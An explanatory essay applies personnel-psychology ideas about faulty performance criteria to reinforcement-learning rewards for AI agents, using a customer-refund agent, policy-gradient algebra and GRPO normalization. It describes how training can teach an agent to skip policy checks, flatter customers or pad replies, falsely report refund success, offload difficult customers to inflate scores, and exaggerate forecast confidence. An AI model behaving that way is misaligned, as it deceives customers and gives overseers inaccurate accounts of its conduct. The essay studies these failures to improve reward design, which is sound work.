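# Reward signals that credit an AI agent for circumstances instead of conduct

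## The criterion problem and how AI systems are rewarded

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system attempts a task, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high score. The reward may come from a person's rating, a program that checks the result, or another AI model acting as a judge. In each case the reward depends on more than the agent's behaviour. An easy task or a generous rater can raise the reward, and a broken tool can lower it, even though the agent did not cause any of these.

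Industrial-organizational (I-O) psychologists, who study people at work, faced the same difficulty when they tried to measure how well employees do their jobs. They call a measure used to judge performance a criterion, and the difficulty of finding a sound one the criterion problem. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the field's professional society in the United States, lists absenteeism, turnover and job performance among the most common criteria. It warns that conclusions based on a faulty criterion may mislead the people who act on them. In AI training, the reward serves as the criterion, and a faulty one does harm more directly because the training algorithm acts on every score without anyone reviewing it first.

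### A refund agent and two attempts

An online shop might use a language model as a customer-service agent for refunds, with software tools for looking up an order, checking it against the refund policy, and sending money. The shop scores each conversation in two ways. Task completion is 1 if the refund has gone out by the end of the conversation and 0 otherwise. The customer also leaves a star rating, which the shop rescales from 0 (one star) to 1 (five stars). The reward is the average of the two scores.

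In one conversation, a customer asks for a refund on a faulty kettle. The agent looks up the order, confirms that the purchase falls within the refund period, and calls the payment tool with the right amount. The tool returns an error because the payment provider is having an outage. The agent tries again, tells the customer plainly that the money has not gone out, and passes the case to a human colleague. Completion is 0, the annoyed customer leaves two stars, worth 0.25, and the reward is 0.125.

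In another conversation, a customer asks for a refund on a coat. The agent sends the amount the customer typed without looking up or checking anything. The payment tool works, the customer happens to be entitled to that sum, and he leaves five stars. The reward is 1, the highest possible. A manager who read both transcripts would prefer how the agent handled the kettle, but the training algorithm receives only the two rewards, and the one for the coat is higher.

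### Ultimate and actual criteria

In 1949, the psychologist Robert Thorndike drew the field's basic distinction, between the ultimate criterion and the actual criterion. As the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) recounts, he defined the ultimate criterion as the complete final goal of a type of selection or training. For the refund agent, it includes everything the shop wants: correct decisions, honest explanations, no money sent to fraudsters, and customers who come back. Nobody can compute the ultimate criterion, whereas the actual criterion is the measure in use, here the average of completion and stars.

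A psychologist can check a hiring test against later job performance, but has no further standard for checking the measure of job performance itself. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, gives this as the reason the problem has been so hard to solve. Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* defines a measure's relevance as the percentage of variance in the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion accounts for. If the two correlated at 0.7, relevance would be 0.7 squared, or 49%. Since the ultimate criterion cannot be measured, people have to argue for a measure's relevance from indirect evidence, such as its agreement with other measures. That agreement is often modest. A 1995 meta-analysis cited in *Evaluating Criterion* put the corrected correlation between objective and subjective measures of employee performance at 0.389, which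 means that they share about 15% of their variance. The refund agent's reward combines one objective measure and one subjective measure.

The drawback of a convenient criterion became clear in the Second World War. The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) describes how the US Army Air Forces chose pilots with psychological tests and checked the tests against completion of training. By that standard the tests worked very well. In a trial group of 1,311 men who entered training regardless of their scores, everyone in the lowest of nine score bands dropped out, compared with 23.9% in the highest. Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins then looked for a measure of combat flying. They asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name colleagues they would be glad to fly beside and colleagues they would not. None of the tests devised to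 predict success in training predicted the combat measures to any marked degree, and the Army's own combat studies had the same result. Part of the gap may be statistical, because only men who had passed training reached combat, and a narrower range of ability weakens any correlation. Even so, the services had learned very little about who would fight well from years of refining the tests.

### Four kinds of criterion bias

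In *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) classified the ways a criterion can be biased. They complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but gave little systematic thought to the criteria they validated them against. SIOP lists Brogden and Taylor's four types of bias as deficiency, contamination, scale unit bias and distortion.

**Deficiency** is the part of the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion leaves out. The National Research Council points out that military training grades may omit tasks that require a recruit to handle equipment, although the job may depend on them. The refund agent's reward omits the policy check, so an agent that never performs it loses nothing as long as the money arrives. Deficiency also affects the tests that developers run on finished systems. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis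 of 194,955 benchmark questions, sorted by the model capabilities named in the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% went to the tendency to state falsehoods and none went to the capacity to evade human oversight.

**Contamination** is variation in the actual criterion that comes from outside the ultimate criterion. Gottfredson notes that critics have long objected to seemingly objective measures such as production records and sales volume because working conditions beyond the worker's control affect them. A literature review from the early 1950s, later released by the Army Research Institute, collected similar objections, including that accidents often have causes outside the individual's control and that promotion depends on the state of business. For the refund agent, the payment outage and a customer's bad day are both contamination. *Evaluating Criterion* divides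 contamination into random measurement error and systematic bias. The distinction matters because only random errors tend to cancel over many measurements.

**Scale unit bias** arises when equal steps on a measure represent unequal changes in what it measures. On a supervisor's five-point form, going from 4 to 5 may take far more improvement than going from 2 to 3. Star ratings have the same defect. An agent that raises ten customers' ratings from one star to two gains as much as an agent that raises ten from four to five, though the shop may value those results quite differently. In the same year, Brogden and Taylor proposed a remedy they called the dollar criterion. According to the Army Research Institute review, it multiplies the number of units a worker produces by the value of each unit, so that different kinds of work can be added together.

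**Distortion** is the improper weighting of elements combined into one score. The US Marine Corps once combined riflemen's test results by giving twelve core duties a weight of 0.60, a single live-fire exercise 0.25 and two supplementary tasks 0.15. Live fire had the highest correlation with the total of any task (0.66), although its own scores were only moderately repeatable (reliability 0.45). The National Research Council attributes this partly to the weight. Whether the weight was improper depends on how much of a rifleman's job is shooting, which a correlation cannot show. In the refund case, suppose the shop added a score for following policy and gave it a weight of 0.1, against 0.9 for completion. An agent that rightly refused an ineligible request would earn 0.1, while one that paid it would earn 0.9.

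### Performance as behaviour

The types of bias all depend on some idea of what performance is, and the field had no developed model of it until the 1980s. The psychologist John Campbell proposed one that many colleagues came to accept. In *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance*, Campbell and Wiernik (2015) define performance as things people do that contribute to the organization's goals. They separate it from its determinants, such as knowledge and skill, and from its outcomes, such as sales or a share price. An outcome depends partly on performance and partly on other factors, and people should not be held responsible for the part they can't control.

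The definition makes an exception for outcomes almost wholly under the individual's control, where measuring the outcome is measuring performance. How often individuals have that much control varies a great deal. Campbell and Wiernik note that the results of mutual-fund managers appear to have no reliability from one year to the next, so last year's return doesn't indicate who manages money well. In professional golf, only a few players ever win a major tournament, but scores are spread far more evenly, so counting wins would exaggerate the differences between players.

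Viswesvaran and Ones do not accept this separation, and their definition in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* includes outcomes alongside actions and behaviour. This has some merit, since employers hire people to get results, and results are usually easier to record than behaviour. Campbell's definition also has a drawback, because somebody must decide which actions serve the goals, and an employer who is wrong about that will reward the wrong behaviour, however precisely it measures that behaviour. For an AI agent, though, the choice depends on how much of the variation in the result the agent controls, which is the condition in Campbell's exception. An agent writing a mathematical proof that a program will check controls nearly all of it, while the refund agent controls very little during a payment outage.

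Conduct here means what the agent does given what it can observe at the time. Circumstances are influences on the reward that the agent's actions do not cause. The outage is a circumstance. The agent observes the error message, and how it responds to the message is conduct.

### From ratings and results to a changed policy

Ratings and results reach the agent by different routes. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard one for human judgments. People often find it easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, so developers show annotators two replies to the same message and record which they prefer. The developers then train a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. It learns to score replies so that the scores reproduce the annotators' choices. The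 usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the probability of a choice to the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, each reply has an even chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring reply has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change these chances, because the formula uses only the gap. So a circumstance that raises an annotator's opinion of both replies equally does not affect the comparison, although it would raise a star rating by the full amount.

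An outcome reward comes from a verifier, a program or model that automatically checks whether the final result of an attempt is correct, rather than from a model of human opinion. The verifier might check whether the software passes its tests, the answer matches the key, or the refund has gone out. The whole attempt, called a rollout, then receives one score, and in the simplest form of training every step shares that score. In the kettle conversation, the order lookup, the policy check and the honest message to the customer all receive the same low completion score as the failed payment call.

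Either kind of reward then changes the policy, which is the set of probabilities with which the model chooses each reply or action in a given situation. The algorithm raises the probability of what the agent did in rollouts that scored well and lowers it for rollouts that scored badly, usually by comparison with a reference value called a baseline. With a learned reward model, as Liu and colleagues explain, developers commonly maximize

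average reward − τ × (divergence of the policy from a reference policy)

where the reference is the model as it stood before this stage of training and τ sets how strongly the penalty holds it there. Without the penalty the policy may drift towards replies that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. A widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, also limits the size of each update.

Applied to the two refund conversations, the algorithm makes the agent slightly more likely to skip the policy check and slightly less likely to look up the order first. Two conversations barely change the agent's behavior, but thousands can change it noticeably if their scores are skewed in the same direction.

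### Five parts of a reward

A simple sum keeps the influences on a reward apart. Measured from the average over all attempts, the reward R for one attempt is

R = C + S + I + J + e

where C is conduct, S is circumstances, I is the interaction of conduct with circumstances, J is the rater effect, and e is residual error.

Suppose the payment tool is faulty half the time, and when it is faulty, calls often fail but a retry sometimes succeeds. Suppose also that the agent is careful half the time and careless the other half. The invented figures below give the share of refunds completed.

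| | Tool working | Tool faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful conduct | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Careless conduct | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The overall average is 0.55. Careful attempts average 0.65, so careful conduct contributes +0.10. Attempts with a working tool average 0.85, so this circumstance contributes +0.30. Adding both to the average predicts 0.95 for a careful attempt with a working tool. The actual value in the table is 0.90, and the difference of −0.05 is the interaction. In this shop, the state of the payment tool affects the score three times as much as the agent's care does.

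The interaction between the agent's care and the tool's condition should have its own term because the agent is partly responsible for it. Care adds 0.10 to the completion rate when the tool works and 0.30 when it is faulty, since only a careful agent retries. If a shop discarded every conversation with a faulty tool because the fault was not the agent's, it would lose the conversations in which good conduct raises the completion rate most.

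Customers' star ratings are subject to a rater effect. Some customers never give five stars, and this tendency to score everything lower or higher than other raters do is called severity. A rater effect can also favour some replies over others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that sustained psychological strain among paid annotators may shift which replies they prefer. In its mathematical model, such a shift can survive averaging over many raters and enter the learned reward. The paper includes a plan for an audit but no experiment yet, so the size of the effect is unknown.

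Residual error is whatever error remains, such as when a customer taps the wrong star. Gottfredson shows that how much harm it does depends on how the measure is used. An employer who pays or promotes people based on an unreliable score rewards error more often than necessary. An employer who uses the same score only to choose between hiring tests will choose the same tests as with a reliable score if the sample is large enough. Training an AI agent resembles both cases, because each update depends on a single noisy score, as a bonus does, but the final policy depends on many scores together.

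A single reward is one number that depends on five unknowns, so the kettle conversation's 0.125 could reflect good conduct during an outage or bad conduct on a normal day. Telling these apart requires a record of the circumstances, or repeated attempts under conditions that are deliberately varied or held fixed.

### Contamination that the agent controls

Suppose the refund agent learns to praise its customers or pad its messages with reassuring detail, and its star ratings rise. By the definition above, this increase is contamination, because the shop does not value flattery or length. But the increase comes from the agent's conduct, not its circumstances, so in the five-term sum it falls under C, together with the effect of checking the policy. Correcting the reward for outages and severe raters would therefore not remove it.

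I-O psychologists have tended to list contaminants that employees control together with ones they don't. Campbell and Wiernik's possible contaminants of a supervisor's rating include both the employee's strategies for managing impressions and the rater's opportunity to observe, which the employee may not control. Training needs to treat the two kinds separately, because an agent can readily learn to flatter but cannot learn to cause fewer outages at a payment provider. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats sycophancy, the tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of the truth, as a measurable trait of a model, which makes it a matter of conduct.

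Length is the easiest such feature to test. In a small check, *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026), a study of automated coaching for rock climbers, added a neutral sentence to pieces of feedback and had the language model GPT-4o score them again. The added words, roughly that someone had made the observation during practice, contained no advice. The average specificity score rose from 2.95 to 3.00, and the score for how usable the advice was rose from 2.20 to 2.25. Differences of 0.05 hardly matter when a judge scores a fixed set of texts, but they could matter more in training, because an agent can add such a sentence to every reply it writes.

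People at work respond to incentives in a similar way. Gottfredson describes how supervisors and employees may begin to game a rating once pay or promotion depends on it, and cites a finding that scores collected for research are sometimes uncorrelated with scores on the same measure collected for appraisal. A measure that tracked an AI agent's conduct well before training may therefore track it less well afterwards.

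### Where the two fields already meet

Some of these connections have appeared in print. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023) urges AI researchers to adopt the methods of human testing. It uses "contamination" to mean that test questions appeared in a model's training data, which is different from contamination of a criterion. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies methods that educational researchers developed for human essay markers to AI judges. These methods measure severity and halo, the spread of an overall impression into scores meant to be separate. *Measurement Without Validity* applies two further standards to the evaluation of AI agents: whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and whether its scorers agree.

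All three draw more on educational and psychological testing than on the study of work, and they deal mainly with evaluating AI systems, not training them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* does concern training, but only the raters' part in it. Nobody appears to have published an application of the criterion problem itself to the rewards from which agents learn. Treating a reward as an actual criterion, sorting its faults by Brogden and Taylor's types, holding an agent to Campbell's definition of performance and describing the refund agent's score as a five-term sum are therefore all analogies. They can fail where an agent differs from an employee. An employee may discount an unfair rating, but a training algorithm applies every reward it receives. Developers can also run an agent through the same task hundreds of times under conditions they choose, which no employer can do with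 an employee.

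## When an outside influence changes what the system learns

A payment outage lowers the refund agent's reward, but it does not necessarily change what the agent learns. If outages are equally common during careful and careless attempts, they slow training, but their effects cancel out over many attempts. If they are more common during careful attempts, the agent may learn to be careless. This difference follows from how training algorithms use rewards to update the agent's policy.

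### The policy gradient and the baseline

A language model's policy depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average reward fastest. Computing it exactly would mean trying every possible reply, so algorithms estimate it from sampled attempts. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, give the standard estimate, which for a single action is

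(R − b) × D, where D = ∇ log π(a | s)

Here, s is everything the agent has observed so far, a is its action, π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that action, R is the reward and b is the baseline. The direction term D points towards parameters that make the action more probable. A reward above the baseline moves the parameters in that direction, and a reward below it moves them in the opposite direction. In a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the algorithm sums the estimates for all tokens.

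In the smallest case, a single parameter θ sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B, with p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). D is then 1 − p after A and −p after B. If A earns 1.0, B earns 0.8, and the agent chooses each half the time, the estimate without a baseline is 0.5 after A and −0.4 after B, which averages 0.05. With a baseline of 0.9, the estimate is 0.05 after either action, so the average is the same but the estimate no longer varies.

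A baseline never changes the average, because D itself averages to zero. Summing over all actions,

Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

since the probabilities always add up to 1. Any quantity that stays the same whichever action the agent picks therefore drops out.

Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization trains a second model to predict the reward. Group-relative training has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. One version, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), uses the average reward of the other attempts as each attempt's baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the whole group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

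Including an attempt in its own baseline is harmless, because a slightly larger step size makes up for it. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for a group of G attempts, the result is exactly (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out value. If three of eight attempts succeed, a success gets 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 when compared with the group average and 1 − 2/7 ≈ 0.714 when compared with the average of the other seven. The first value is seven-eighths of the second. The same reasoning does not apply to dividing by the standard deviation.

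### Why an unrelated influence averages out

Now let the reward be f(s, a) + X, where f is what the action earns and X is an outside influence such as an outage. If X is independent of the action once s is known, its contribution to the average estimate is

E[X × D | s] = E[X | s] × E[D | s] = E[X | s] × 0 = 0

The first step uses the independence, and the second uses the fact that D averages to zero. Even frequent, severe outages can therefore leave the expected gradient unchanged.

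X does add noise to the gradient estimate. With the baseline set at the average reward, the added variance is the variance of X multiplied by the average of D². In the example with A and B, suppose an outage lowers the reward by 1.0 and affects 35% of attempts at random. The variance of X is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, and D² is always 0.25, so the estimate has a variance of 0.057, or a standard deviation of 0.24. The gradient itself is only 0.05. The agent needs about 90 attempts to reduce the standard error to half the size of the gradient, whereas without outages a single attempt gives the exact gradient.

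The same reasoning applies to the honest message in the kettle conversation, which shared the low score of the failed payment. Suppose that after an error the agent tells the customer the truth 95% of the time and falsely reports success 5% of the time, and that the reward is 1 below the baseline either way. Each true message lowers θ, the parameter that favours honesty, by 0.05 times the step size, and each false message raises it by 0.95 times the step size. On average, 100 outages produce 95 small decreases and 5 large increases, which cancel. A short run can stray far from that average. In any 20 outages, there is a 36% chance that the agent never sends a false message, and then every update makes honesty less likely.

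### Subtracting the outside part of the reward

Most agents act over many steps, and an outside influence in one step may affect the next. Researchers describe such problems with a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the present state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state and of the reward. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, proved when a learner may ignore the outside part of the reward altogether. They split the state into an exogenous part x, which the agent cannot influence, and an endogenous part e, which it can. Their theorem has two conditions:

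P(x′, e′ | x, e, a) = P(x′ | x) × P(e′ | x, e, a)

R = R_exo(x) + R_end(x, e, a)

The first condition requires that neither the action nor the endogenous state affects how x changes. The second requires the reward to be the sum of R_exo(x), which depends only on x, and a second term, R_end. When both hold, any policy that is best for R_end is also best for the full reward. The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left, R_exo(x) is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which action is best. With more steps left, the same is true of all future exogenous rewards, because no action changes the future of x.

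The agent may still need to know x. In slides for the paper, Dietterich and colleagues give the example of a car learning to drive someone to work, where the travel time depends mostly on other drivers. The car should not be penalized for heavy traffic, but it has to see the traffic to choose a route. The theorem allows for this by letting R_end depend on x. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the 2018 approach for filtering out exogenous information that could improve the policy. But in the 2018 experiments, every learner observed the complete state, and only the reward differed.

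In those experiments, the algorithms also had to identify which variables were exogenous. They searched recorded data for combinations of state variables whose next values did not depend on the action, fitted a regression to predict the reward from those combinations, and trained on the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. One test used five days of hourly data from a mobile network with 105 cells. The agent set the signal threshold at which a phone may switch frequency bands, and its reward fell with the percentage of users short of bandwidth, which depends heavily on how many people are using the network. Learners with the adjusted reward converged in 165 steps. By then, the learner with the full reward had improved 73% as much as they had, and it needed another 90 steps to catch up.

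Subtraction does not always speed up learning. According to Dietterich and colleagues, it reduces the number of trials needed to estimate a policy's value only if

Var(exogenous return) > −2 × Cov(exogenous return, endogenous return)

where a return is the total reward over an attempt. If good luck tends to coincide with poor results from the agent's own actions, the two partly cancel in the total, and removing the luck exposes the full variation in the rest. The researchers built a problem of this kind, with a variance of 0.235 against a threshold of 0.388, and a learner given the true endogenous reward did learn more slowly. To their surprise, learners that used the estimated split kept pace with the full reward, apparently because the algorithms had found exogenous variation that the designers had not noticed. A later paper by two of the authors, Trimponias and Dietterich's *Reinforcement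 Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), keeps the additive condition and extends the theory.

### Partly controllable decision processes

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) uses the same split to help an agent learn from fewer attempts. In what the paper calls partially controllable MDPs, the agent already knows how its own actions work and has to learn only how the outside world behaves. A stock trader, for example, knows that buying ten shares adds ten to the holding, but not what the price will do. Agents ordinarily have to try unfamiliar actions to find out what follows, but a trader who doesn't move the market learns as much about prices by holding as by selling, and so doesn't need to explore deliberately.

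The saving shows up in the regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. For standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, the known upper bound on regret grows with the square root of

(exogenous states) × (controllable states) × (actions) × (episodes)

The version by Maran and colleagues removes the numbers of controllable states and actions from this product, apart from logarithmic factors. In their trading test, with 101 possible holdings and 101 actions, this shrinks the main term about a hundredfold. Their method converged within 10 to 100 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning improved slowly. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret that grows with the square root of the number of exogenous states times the number of episodes, so a complicated environment remains slow to learn about even when the agent cannot affect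 it.

Liang and colleagues attribute this efficiency to replay. If the rules are known, you can replay a recorded sequence of prices or customer orders to calculate what any policy would have earned, even one that nobody tried. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) uses the same property to evaluate policies on historical records. But Liang and colleagues also prove that learning without exploration can fail when the reward function or the effect of the actions is unknown, with losses that grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

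The refund agent only partly meets these conditions. A shop could record when the payment provider was down and replay the outages against a new policy. It could not replay a customer's side of the conversation, because nobody knows how she would have answered a message she never received. The guarantees of Maran and colleagues also require that the agent observe every exogenous variable and that there be few enough states to list in a table, and a conversation in ordinary language meets neither requirement.

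### A reversed ranking in logged data

All of these results depend on the circumstance being unrelated to the action, but in records of past work the two are often related. For example, the shop's staff might have used two refund procedures. Procedure A is worth 1.0 and procedure B is worth 0.8, and an outage subtracts 1.0 from either. Staff mostly used A when the payment system was already having problems, because A includes extra checks.

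| | Reward in calm periods | Reward in outages | Share of uses during outages | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Procedure B | 0.8 | −0.2 | 10% | 0.7 |

A is better by 0.2 in both calm periods and outages, yet B has the higher average by 0.3. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the logs contain equal numbers of each procedure and the algorithm treats them as its own attempts, the estimated gradient is 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −0.075 when the correct value is +0.05, so the agent learns to prefer B. More logs of the same kind make the estimate more precise but don't correct it. With these values, the ranking flips whenever A's outage rate exceeds B's by more than 20 percentage points.

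Comparing the procedures separately within calm and outage periods restores the correct order. Random assignment avoids the problem. If outages affect 35% of all attempts and a coin toss selects the procedure, A averages 0.65 and B averages 0.45. An agent that learns from its own fresh attempts gets random assignment with almost no extra work, because it samples each action from its policy and the random draw is unrelated to the payment provider. The agent may choose A more often after seeing an error message, but the message is then part of s, and the derivation compares actions within the same s.

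The risk returns when developers train on human demonstrations, old conversations, or attempts by several model versions that ran on different days. Preference data can have the same defect if certain kinds of users tend to receive certain kinds of replies.

Comparing actions within periods works only under two conditions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to an agent's individual steps, takes both from the statistics of causal inference. First, among attempts with the same recorded circumstances, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well either action would have done. Second, each action must have some chance of occurring in each circumstance. If staff had used A in every outage and B in every calm period, the logs would contain no attempts with A and B under the same circumstances to compare.

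Zhang proves that when a relevant circumstance is missing from the record, it may be impossible to determine even whether an action helps or hurts. In a version of the proof set in the shop, staff use A on busy days and B on quiet days, every refund succeeds, and the logs do not record which days were busy. If B would have failed on busy days and A would have worked on any day, A is better by half a refund on average. If A would have failed on quiet days and B would have worked on any day, B is better by the same amount. The logs are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart. Developers can find out which action is better by running both from the same starting point, if they can restore it.

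### The same distinction in personnel selection

Psychologists reached a similar conclusion about hiring tests. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), in a passage that cites Brogden and Taylor's *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, describes contamination as most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictors, the tests an employer uses to forecast performance. It quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach's particular worry that a faulty criterion could make one predictor look more valid and another less valid, which is what the outages did to procedures A and B.

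The two problems have the same algebra. A test's usefulness depends on its covariance with performance Y. If the criterion in use is Y + Z, where Z is contamination, then

Cov(test, Y + Z) = Cov(test, Y) + Cov(test, Z)

and the last term vanishes when the test has nothing to do with Z. The policy gradient is also a covariance, between the reward and the direction term D, because D averages to zero. The action takes the place of the test score.

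A sales department might compare two tests that correlate with selling ability at 0.5 and 0.4. It judges sales staff by revenue, which depends equally on ability and on the wealth of the assigned territory. If neither test correlates with territory, the correlations with revenue drop to 0.35 and 0.28, and the first test still ranks higher. Gottfredson notes that an unreliable criterion likewise lowers every test's weight in proportion. But if managers have been giving the best territories to people who did well on the second test, so that it correlates with territory at 0.3, its correlation with revenue rises to 0.49 and it ranks above the better test.

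Such reversals have happened in practice. *When High Validity May Indicate a Faulty Criterion* (Gulliksen, 1976) reports many cases in which tests that should have predicted well did badly, or vice versa, and changing the criterion often reversed the results. Gulliksen objects that test developers usually accept the available criterion as final and revise the tests to agree with it. Similarly, a training algorithm automatically revises the policy to agree with the reward.

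The parallel is weaker on the remedy, because an employer can never assign test scores by lottery, as developers can an agent's actions.

### Circumstances that multiply the reward

Some circumstances scale the differences in reward between actions instead of adding the same amount to every reward. For example, one group of customers may use all five stars, while another gives almost everyone three or four. A positive multiplier that doesn't depend on the action cannot change which action is best in any one situation. But it can change how training trades off one situation against another, and training a language model involves many such trade-offs because the same parameters govern all its replies.

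Suppose half the shop's customers prefer brief replies by 0.2 on a common scale, and the other half prefer detailed replies by 0.1. An agent that cannot tell the groups apart should be brief, for an average gain of 0.05. But if the second group's star ratings exaggerate differences threefold, its preference for detail counts as 0.3, and the agent learns to give detailed replies. Subtracting each customer's average rating would not help, because that leaves the spread of the ratings unchanged.

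A related problem arises when the benefit of careful conduct depends on circumstances. In the earlier table of completion rates, care added 0.10 with a working payment tool and 0.30 with a faulty one. Suppose the reward also subtracts 0.15 for the extra computing that care requires, and the agent has to decide how careful to be before it knows whether the tool works. If the tool is faulty in half of all attempts, care adds 0.20 on average, which is more than the deduction. If it is faulty in 5%, care adds only 0.11, which is less than the deduction. An agent trained during a month with many outages therefore learns a different policy from one trained during a month with few, even though outages struck every kind of attempt equally often. Under the theorem of Dietterich and colleagues, the interaction belongs in the endogenous reward, and subtracting the average effect of outages does not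 remove it. The developers also have to make the outage rate in training match the rate the agent will face later.

### Division by the group's standard deviation

After subtracting the group average from each reward, GRPO applies its own multiplier by dividing by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, with k successes among G attempts, σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. Bay and Yearick show that the size of the resulting update is proportional to σ with this division and to σ² without it.

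| Successes out of 8 | σ | Size relative to an even split, without division | Size relative to an even split, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 44% | 66% |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, says the formula reacts most strongly to tasks where nearly every attempt has the same result. This is true of the one failure in a group with seven successes, which gets an adjusted reward of −2.65, compared with −1 for each failure in an even group. But the update as a whole is still largest for an even split. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) accordingly makes the opposite criticism, that GRPO neglects groups of users whose pass rates are very high or very low. The two sources make different comparisons. Dividing by the group's standard deviation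 gives extreme groups more weight than they would have without it, but still less than evenly split ones.

In effect, the division makes training maximize 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.15 then counts 1.7 times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that division raises the share of the weight that falls on extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. A developer might want that, and in their simulated training run GRPO improved on the hardest tasks while the version without division stalled on them. But a flaky tool can also make a task look hard, and the formula gives that task the same extra weight. Removing the division, however, leaves the gradient estimate with higher variance, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes.

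When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the balance between tasks. It can do more damage when rewards take many values and the outcome is partly random, because it can then change which answer is best on a single task. Suppose an agent must state the probability of an event whose true chance is 70%. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so an honest forecast gets the highest reward on average. In a group of two attempts, one forecasts 70% and the other 90%. The 90% forecast gets 0.25 more than the other if the event happens and 1.10 less if it doesn't, which averages to 0.15 less. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempt with the higher reward +1 and the other −1, however large the gap. The 90% forecast gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so its average is now +0.4 and the agent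 learns to exaggerate.

Bereket and Leskovec observed this in training. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own true probability. With GRPO, the simple model they trained moved to the most extreme forecasts available, 1% or 99%, in every category. The average gap between forecast and actual frequency was 0.24 with GRPO, but below 0.01 with Proximal Policy Optimization, RLOO, and GRPO without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of real gene-perturbation experiments. The gap was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other methods. Accuracy was nearly the same for all the methods, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the fault.

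Division can cause errors other than overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves that division leaves the target unchanged only if the spread of rewards within the group is the same for every outcome. Otherwise, it may sharpen the forecasts, flatten them, or shift probability from one outcome to another. *AlphaBet* keeps the subtraction and drops the division. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds a further distortion when an attempt's reward depends on the other attempts in its group, for example when unusual answers earn a bonus. Division moved the mix of answers that training settles on by up to 0.19 in probability, and trained models with nine billion parameters came within 0.01 of the calculated values.

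Some developers discard groups with identical rewards because the agent learns nothing from them, but this introduces another bias. For a task that the agent solves 10% of the time, the remaining groups of eight have an average success rate of 17.6%, so the baseline is too high. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias. The practical harm depends on how the developer replaces the discarded groups. If the developer draws new tasks at random, the balance between tasks stays the same, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. If the developer repeats the same task until it produces a group with mixed rewards, that task gets extra weight.

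### Circumstances that the agent chooses or causes

An agent may also learn to affect what its designers regard as a circumstance. The refund agent can hand a conversation over to a human colleague. Suppose easy customers give it an average rating of 0.9, difficult ones give 0.4, and half of its customers are difficult, so its overall average is 0.65. If conversations that it hands over don't count, it can raise its average to 0.9 by handing over every difficult customer, without treating anyone better. Random sampling of actions doesn't prevent this, because the choice of action really does change the reward, and the policy gradient favors actions that raise the average reward whether or not they improve the agent's conduct.

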